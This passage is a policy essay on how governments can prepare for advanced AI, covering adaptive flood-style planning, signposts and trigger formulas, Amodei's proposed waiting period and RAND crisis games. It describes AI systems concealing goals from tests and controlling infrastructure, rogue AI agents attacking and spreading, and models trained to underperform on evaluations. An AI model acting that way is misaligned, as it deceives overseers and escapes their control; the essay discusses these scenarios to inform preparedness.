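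The main counterargument is that resilience assumes a society gets the chance to recover. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than a normal technology, and that work on governance and alignment is urgent. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals and already controls critical infrastructure, while incidents look isolated and repairs appear to work. A government cannot recover from a failure it has not noticed, and backups are of little use if the system that threatens them also manages them.

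The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues support the same conclusion. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated up to 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable, so a single gap could defeat the whole response, and a half-finished resilience programme might achieve almost nothing. Suppose a government had all 12 and each worked 90% of the time, independently. The chance of all 12 working together would be $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%. Raising each one to 95% would increase that chance to only 54%.

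Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience alongside alignment, as part of a broad portfolio of defences. The disagreement is over how much money and attention each should get, which depends on the threat. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues rated, and existing institutions could already supply some of what the biological and cyber scenarios required. A government with a limited budget could therefore start with these threats, since each improvement is likely to help by itself. For loss of control, it would need to fund nearly all the capabilities together and also spend heavily on prevention.

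## Plans that change when the evidence does

With an adaptive plan, a government can choose its safeguards in stages, taking the first steps now and stating in advance what evidence would make it take the next ones. Flood engineers have long experience with such plans, because a large barrier takes decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

### When a policy stops working

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier planning methods into one that water managers now use in several countries. Planners first state an objective they can measure, such as how often an area may flood. They then work out each possible action's adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objective. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 cm. They use scenarios only after this, to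 estimate when those conditions could arrive. Haasnoot and colleagues call this time the action's "sell-by date" and accept a rough estimate, such as 40 to 60 years.

If scientists revise their projections, the sell-by date moves but the tipping point stays at 50 cm. Separating the two would be useful in planning for AI, where forecasters have moved their dates by a year or more within months.

The planners next draw the actions as lines on a metro-style map. Each line ends at the action's tipping point, where they must switch to another action. In Haasnoot and colleagues' example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and C would do so in all but one, in which the planners would have to switch again. B would last only about five years. The map comes with a scorecard of costs and side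 effects, so a minister can see how much choosing C would save and how much it would cost if a second switch were needed.

To know when to switch, planners choose signposts to watch and set a trigger for each. When a trigger is reached, officials might defend the plan against a new problem, adjust it or take advantage of good news. They reassess the whole plan only if its main assumptions have failed. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method only on paper, using a real Dutch water problem. They acknowledge that watching a single plan can't prove a planning method works.

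### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood plan has been running since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city from storm tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, expects the barrier to be sufficient until about 2070. The fact sheet *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds for the next steps, and the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* the current deadlines.

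| Step | Finish before | Expected deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | The 1-in-1,000-year water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier | The 1-in-1,000-year water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 |

The limit on closures exists because engineers need time to maintain the gates. The last step has seven options, including a new barrier further downstream. Design and construction take so long that the agency must choose by 2040 to have the result working by 2070. To keep all the options open until then, it needs rights to land for each of them, including some it will never use.

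The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a summary of the first five-year review, reports on ten indicators, starting with sea level. The ten-year review found that the sea was rising about as fast as the planners had expected, so if the agency had tracked only sea level, it would have kept its deadlines. But the barrier was closing more often, and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that this could bring forward the work upstream. The agency moved the deadline for that work from 2065 to 2050.

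It also moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* adds that planning the downstream work will take 10 to 15 years instead of five, so the planners had misjudged how long their own work would take more than how fast the sea would rise.

The planners first assumed that, at worst, the sea would add 4.2 m of water by 2100. They later cut that figure to 2.7 m, but this did not change what they needed to build first.

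In *Before the flood*, the flood scientist Hannah Cloke criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the present barrier was completed 31 years after the flood of 1953. The new schedule allows 30 years, so it has little slack if the sea rises faster. London can wait only because its defences are good today and cheap repairs can extend their life, which is true of few governments' preparations for AI.

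### Signposts for AI

The Dutch government has a similar national plan for floods and fresh water, the Delta Programme, and a Signal Group of ten experts who watch for reasons to change it. According to *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018), the group's signposts must be measurable, give reliable warning early enough to act, and convince the officials responsible. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) adds that the whole set should cover the important changes with as few signposts as possible.

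Some signposts track outside conditions, such as sea level, and others track results, such as flood damage. For AI, tests of what models can do are the first kind, and job losses or successful cyberattacks are the second. A government would want both, because the first kind usually gives earlier warning and the second is more persuasive.

| Signpost | Who collects it | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
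| Tests of dangerous abilities | Developers, non-profits, the AI Security Institute | The EU, for the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Serious incidents | Developers | The EU and California |
| How far AI speeds up AI research | Developers, with some outside checks | California in part, through summaries of risks from internal use |
| Use of AI by businesses | Statistical offices | National governments |
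| Jobs, pay and benefit claims | Statistical and tax offices | National governments |

Under the EU AI Act, developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that refuse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), says the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

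Governments have the most power over economic data, but their surveys can still fail. So few people answered Britain's Labour Force Survey in 2023 that statisticians suspended some of its estimates. Payroll tax records are more dependable because employers have to file them.

Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. For AI, the weak point is "for whom", because no ministry has to respond even to METR's study of Anthropic, which is probably the most detailed signpost that exists. After Anthropic's redactions, METR could at least publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

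It is hard to find a government AI plan that resembles the Thames plan, with published triggers and a prepared action for each. The closest equivalent in law is probably the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ training calculations for systemic risk. Training computation is easy to measure and known before anyone uses the model, but the capability that a given amount produces changes over time. If developers kept improving efficiency 2.8-fold a year, the rate that Hobbs and colleagues cite for the years to 2023, they could match a model three years later with about one twenty-second of the computation. A model far below the threshold could then be as capable as one that was above it when the EU agreed the law. The Commission can change the threshold, but it has to notice these efficiency gains in time to do so.

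Companies have gone further than governments. In autumn 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But the company sets this threshold, judges when it has been met and can change it.

### How early a trigger has to be

Suppose a government needs $L$ months to confirm a signal, agree on a response and put it into effect. If capability doubles every $d$ months, then to be ready at a danger level $D$, the government must allow for growth during the delay and set its trigger at

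$$T = \frac{D}{2^{L/d}}$$

or lower. For a response that takes 24 months, the trigger has to be about 11 times below the danger level if capability doubles every seven months, and about 100 times below if it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal reported in November 2026.

The table assumes, for illustration, that some danger begins at a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, though nobody has shown that it does.

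| Time needed to respond | Trigger if capability doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 92 hours | 53 hours |
| 3 months | 124 hours | 94 hours |

The best models had reached about 40 hours by November. A government that needs two years to respond has therefore missed its trigger at either rate. One that needs a year has missed it at the faster rate but has about ten weeks left at the slower one. Even one that needs six months has about six weeks left at the faster rate.

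The time horizon is also an awkward scale for setting triggers. Nguyen and Fithian find that for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take 30, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger set between 2 and 30 minutes would work poorly, because a model could pass it after very little real improvement.

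Measurement error can exceed the whole margin. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 12, more than the 11-fold margin for a two-year response at the slower rate. A cautious government would base its trigger on the top of the interval and accept more false alarms.

The formula also applies to slower changes. For example, a benefits office might receive 120,000 new claims a month and be able to handle 200,000. Temporary staff would raise its limit to 260,000 and take four months to hire. An automated system would raise the limit further but take 18 months to build. If AI makes claims grow by 5% a month, the office should start hiring when claims reach about 165,000 a month. To have the automated system ready before claims reach 260,000, it should have started building at 108,000, so it is already late on the system even though it doesn't need to start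 hiring yet. If it had already done a year of the design and legal work, the system would take only six more months, and the office could wait until claims reached 194,000 to start the rest.

### The evidence dilemma

Early triggers require governments to act on weaker evidence, so they may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary. But if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm, and it may then be too late to respond to a fast-moving risk. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

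Governments can manage the dilemma more easily if they decide on preparation and regulation separately. Suppose that being unprepared for a certain AI incident would add £1 billion to the damage. Drafting emergency rules for £5 million would be worthwhile on average if the chance of the incident were above 0.5%. Imposing those rules on every company now, at a cost of £300 million, would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 30%, even if the rules prevented all the extra damage. A weak signal can therefore be enough to justify drafting rules but not enforcing them. Haasnoot and colleagues likewise suggest that officials respond to weak signals by starting to study what they may need to do.

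Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after the government introduced the bill, partly because officials had already drafted emergency legislation for pandemic influenza. But the House of Commons took the bill through every stage in one day, which left little time for scrutiny. A parliament that wanted both speed and scrutiny for AI could debate and pass a law before an emergency, and leave its strongest powers dormant until an independent body declared that the trigger for using them had been reached. Parliament would then vote within a few weeks on whether to keep the powers in force.

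Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, are meant to keep unneeded rules from staying in force. They do not always work. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause can also end a protection that people still need if the legislature is too deadlocked or busy to renew it. A better clause would require a review of the signposts before the vote, so that legislators have to consider whether the original reason for the law still holds.

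### Amodei's waiting period

Some rules take effect after an easily recognised event, so nobody has to agree on a danger level. In his November essay, Amodei proposes one that would require a company that has finished training a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster than people can supervise it. The waiting period is one of five principles he suggests for a federal law, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and government influence over the pace of development. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

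Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. If a company trained a better model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of research for about 12% of its time as the leading model, compared with 50% to 75% for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company could keep using the previous model during either wait.

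The wait is shorter because a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. Constantin quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The risk of falling behind supports his case for a law that binds all of them, but it also counts against a purely American law, since Chinese developers would not have to wait.

Other objections concern who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay, his first on the subject, by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by asking Congress for binding rules. Even so, slowing the race can benefit whoever is ahead,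 so legislators should not leave the details to Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside the company.

The rule also has practical problems. It needs a definition of a model that advances the frontier, and a company could avoid the wait by releasing many improvements too small to qualify. Someone also has to separate research that improves future models from ordinary programming, much of which AI now does. Evaluators inside the company could check this if they had the access Amodei proposes. Above all, a wait does little good unless somebody uses it to test the model and has the power to extend it. Anthropic has applied this condition to its next model. It delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, to January, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and safety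 work by then.

### How triggers fail

The indicator may stop working when it matters most, and Kinniment and colleagues already find AI harder to measure. Tying a government duty to one test also gives companies a reason to seek low scores on it, including by training models to do badly. It is safer for the law to name the ability that matters and let an expert body choose the tests.

Signposts can also give false alarms. Suppose a government watches five signposts, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in any quarter. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the government acts only when at least two signposts give an alarm in the same quarter, the chance of acting on false alarms alone falls to about 8%. It would lose little sensitivity, because if each signpost had a 70% chance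 of detecting a real change, at least two would detect it 97% of the time. These figures are too optimistic for five benchmarks that share weaknesses, since two tests of coding ability, for example, can fail together. A coding test and a rise in reported incidents are less likely to mislead at the same time.

Even a correct signal may not lead to action. The Dutch Signal Group warned in 2017 that the sea might rise faster than the Delta Programme had assumed, and the government responded with more research. This was reasonable because the plan had decades to run and the warning was uncertain, but with AI the same response could use up most of the available time. Haasnoot and colleagues also found that some of the people involved saw little need for the monitoring system, because the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years.

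Politicians can move a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if the deficit exceeded yearly targets. Congress relaxed the targets two years later and replaced the system in 1990. Legislators will always be able to move triggers, but an independent body can make doing so more embarrassing by publicly announcing when one has been reached.

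Some changes come too suddenly for any trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. AI capability arrives in steps because companies release models one at a time. Cotra points out that Claude Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, yet its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five. A government with a trigger at eight hours would have had no warning before models were well past it. In the British Take-Off scenario, the leading system conceals its goals, so tests of its behaviour might show nothing unusual until it acted. A government would need safeguards against that kind of failure in place before any signpost changed.

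## Crisis exercises, and whether scenario work changes decisions

Safeguards that must work without warning need to be rehearsed. In a crisis exercise, officials act out a hypothetical emergency, usually around a table, and find out which powers, people and plans they lack. Governments have begun to hold such exercises on AI, but it is much less clear whether exercises, or scenarios of any kind, change what governments do.

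### How a crisis game runs

RAND runs a series of "Day After" games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Each game lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games run in 2025, all using the scenario "Robot Insurgency". The players took the roles of the president's most senior national security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

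An expert first briefed the players on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, drones, power and water. The players had to recommend a response before anyone knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Game designers call a new event like this an inject. The players made a second recommendation and reviewed their first, and some groups also worked out what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND's analysts compared the notes from all four runs.

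The inject showed that the possible responses were at odds. Players wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, including over Taiwan, if they suspected China of the attack, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if they suspected a rogue AI agent. The United States could hardly do both, so players put great weight on quickly identifying the attacker. They also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

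Players also found that there was no detailed response plan. They doubted that the government could shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them, and any shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are abroad. Players wanted secure backup communications and staff who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, but most people with that skill work for private companies.

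### The 26 economic games

RAND has run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In November 2026, Sytsma (2026) and three RAND colleagues published a report, also called *Infinite Potential*, on 26 of them. People from government, business and civil society played these 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. The two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", both dealt with severe economic disruption from advanced AI. In the second, players acted as business and civil society leaders (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

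In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put entire categories of workers out of a job very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Unemployment insurance, for example, lasts up to 26 weeks in most American states, which suits a worker between jobs better than one whose occupation has disappeared.

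Other games in the series exposed different gaps. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten games with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe "Two Moonshots", a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for support. Rich Girven, who works on the series, reports that players in the scenario's six runs needed a credible way to verify technical claims. Players in Robot Insurgency had asked for something similar, so the American government's limited ability to examine AI for itself looks like a real weakness.

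### What the games cannot show

Players' agreement about job losses is poor evidence that the losses will happen, because the designers had built economic disruption into the scenarios. The games are better evidence about how government would respond, because if experienced officials cannot name the agency that would handle a problem, there may well be no such agency.

A government also learns little about priorities from a list of missing capabilities, because players do not have to fund what they ask for or give up anything else to get it, and nobody tests whether it would have worked. In a two-hour game with 12 players, each can speak for at most ten minutes on average, and briefings reduce that further.

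The choice of players matters too. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency games, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between games, so a difference between two groups might come from the players or from the changes.

The results also go out of date. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months ahead and generally asks players to assume that technology and politics have not changed much. At its post-2023 growth rate, METR's time horizon for AI models would have grown about eightfold between the first and last of the 26 economic games.

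Repeating a game does not remove its designer's assumptions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI. Facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world and cooperation reduce the danger. These lessons may be sound, but the sessions shared a design, so they are not 43 independent tests of how real governments would behave.

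Language models could make games cheaper to run by playing the roles or judging what happens next. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody should use such a game to inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, an argument for the game's safety that outsiders can check. The model's output determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens. If the model tends to escalate conflicts, users could mistake that tendency for a fact about the world. Human facilitators can introduce the same error, but it is easier to ask them why they made a ruling.

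### Exercises that governments run themselves

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024 and a second that September. In January 2025 it published a playbook, based partly on the two exercises, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents.

In October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to simulate AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system. The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning* (2026) reports that their deputies had already been discussing the idea. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), officials had not announced a date.

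In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives played through a crisis over Taiwan in a war game and weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted work on AI and national security with the think tank CIGI, which published the results as *AI National Security Scenarios*.

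Companies hold exercises for their own purposes. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading AI companies are rehearsing for a political backlash after an AI disaster. A government should not assume that such an exercise has tested what the public would need.

### Use, influence and benefit

A claim that scenario work succeeds can refer to its use, influence or benefit. Scenario work is used when officials consult scenarios or play a game, has influence when they make a different decision as a result, and has a benefit when that decision leads to a better outcome. Use is easy to count, but influence and benefit require a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

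The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first set of AI scenarios "widely across government", including to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This demand suggests that officials find them helpful, but a stress test influences policy only if someone changes or drops a plan because of the result. The health department's adaptation of the scenarios is a well-documented example of use, but it is also unclear whether it changed any decision. CISA's playbook is better evidence of influence, because the exercises helped shape a document that others can follow. The playbook's benefit will depend on whether companies share information during a real attack.

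Teams that revise a plan after a scenario workshop might have revised it anyway. If 20 of 100 policy teams revise a plan after a workshop, and 14 of 100 similar teams revise theirs over the same period without one, the workshop led to about six of the 20 revisions. Some of those six may have made the plan worse.

The British office could measure its influence fairly cheaply, since it already offers departments workshops. It could ask each team to write down its preferred option and its reasons before the workshop, then compare them with the final decision. If more teams applied than it could serve at once, it could choose at random who went first and use the others as a comparison group. Some results would have to stay confidential, but the office could publish how many plans changed and how. Measuring the benefit would take much longer, because most of the futures in the scenarios will never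 happen.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested scenarios more rigorously on individuals than on governments. A common worry is that a vivid story makes people overestimate how likely its events are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both together and 0.14% for the break alone.

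Experts make this error too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). As they imagined each future in more detail, they gave it a higher probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters. A scenario team that asks for probabilities should therefore collect them before and after the workshop, and check that those for mutually exclusive scenarios don't total more than 100%.

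Scenarios can also make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker, a former member of Shell's planning group, reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people tend to make their ranges too narrow. But in field experiments that Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published in 2015, experts judging long-term investments in freight transport became neither more nor less confident overall after using several scenarios. They thought better of an investment if it did well in the scenario they had considered and worse if it did badly. After using several scenarios, they also tended to prefer more flexible investments.

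The preference for flexibility is the most encouraging result for public planners, because the experts were making the kind of choice governments face. The other result is a reason for caution, because a department that spends its afternoon on Take-Off may come away favouring whatever works in that scenario. Teams should therefore give each scenario similar time or vary the order.

Studies of whether scenarios improve decisions have had mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that management students who went through a full scenario process were less swayed by how a choice was worded. But in 2019 Paul Goodwin and colleagues found that people given an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could make worse demand forecasts and production decisions than people given only past data. This is a reason not to use scenarios for short-term questions that good past data can answer.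 None of these experiments followed a government through a crisis, so the best evidence on crisis decisions comes from history.

### Britain's pandemic plans

Few governments had planned for a pandemic as thoroughly as Britain's. Under its 2011 influenza strategy, local planners were asked to prepare for up to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked Britain second in the world, behind the United States.

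Britain's pandemic influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running. This is a reasonable approach to a fast-moving influenza, for which Britain had antiviral drugs and could expect a vaccine within months. But the strategy left the government without detailed plans for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a national lockdown, measures the government turned to when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

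Exercise Cygnus tested the influenza plans over three days in October 2016. It involved more than 950 people, including ministers, health officials and local emergency planners. The exercise began in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic, so players practised coping with widespread illness and had no chance to contain the virus. The official report concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

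Cygnus led ministers to set up a board to improve readiness, and the board's work included the draft legislation behind the Coronavirus Act. But by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Local planners had doubted that social care could take the patients hospitals would need to discharge. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test for the virus.

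In February 2016 officials also held a smaller exercise, Alice, on an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed contact tracing and protective equipment, and asked for a paper comparing quarantine with self-isolation. Officials had therefore considered a different kind of pandemic, but the main strategy, and most of the preparation that followed from it, still focused on influenza.

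The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It criticised the reliance on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and found the 2011 pandemic strategy outdated and too inflexible. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of the human loss and financial cost. The evidence probably does not support a stronger claim.

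### Why the lessons went undone

Acting on a lesson is harder than recording it because it takes money and staff, usually from several organisations, and the benefit may not come for decades. In 2018 the government began moving staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. At one point, 56 of the 94 staff in the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit were working on this, and the pandemic readiness board did not meet for a year. Preparing for Brexit did not complete the work on social care, though former ministers told the inquiry that it had strengthened supply chains and crisis management.

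Secrecy made delay easier. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, four years after the exercise, so parliament and care providers could not ask what had become of the recommendations. Turnover among ministers and officials makes this worse, because a new minister may never learn of a predecessor's promise. An unfinished plan can also reassure people, because leaders whose department has held a large exercise can sincerely say they have prepared for the risk, even though the exercise found that they had not.

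The inquiry recommended that the government hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings of each civil emergency exercise within three months, and publish an action plan within six months. It also called for an independent statutory body to examine preparedness. These changes would let outsiders see when nobody has acted on the findings, though they would not guarantee action. The G7 could adopt the same deadlines for its AI exercises and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

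South Korea is a more hopeful example. After an outbreak of MERS in 2015, it expanded testing and gave its health authorities stronger powers to trace contacts. In December 2019 its disease specialists rehearsed the arrival of an unknown coronavirus from China. Reuters later reported that the exercise had helped them develop tests for Covid-19 within weeks. The exercise probably helped somewhat, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the MERS outbreak, which had given politicians and the public a recent reason to prepare.

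### How far the comparison with AI goes

The pandemic record is most relevant to AI where the problem is institutional. The players in RAND's games asked for response plans, backup systems and clear arrangements with companies, which could all go unfinished for years, as the Cygnus recommendations did. The influenza planners relied on a single scenario. British planners now have five for AI, which protects them from doing the same but not from an assumption that all five share.

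Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Pandemic planners had records of several influenza pandemics, tested models of how diseases spread, and state-run hospitals. AI planners have no equivalent of these. Although viruses evolve, they can't look for gaps in a government's plans as a criminal using AI can.

AI exercises will also go out of date faster. Most of the lessons from Cygnus still applied when Britain first locked down about three years and five months later. After a gap that long, an AI exercise's lessons about which minister takes charge or how to reach a company at night would hold up much better than its lessons about what an AI system can do.

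Some of AI's effects may never look like an emergency. Firms could stop hiring junior staff over several years without any single event, like hospitals filling up in a pandemic, that would bring ministers together. A crisis game would be a poor way to prepare for such a gradual change. Stress tests of ordinary budgets and training programmes, repeated as the employment data change, would suit it better.
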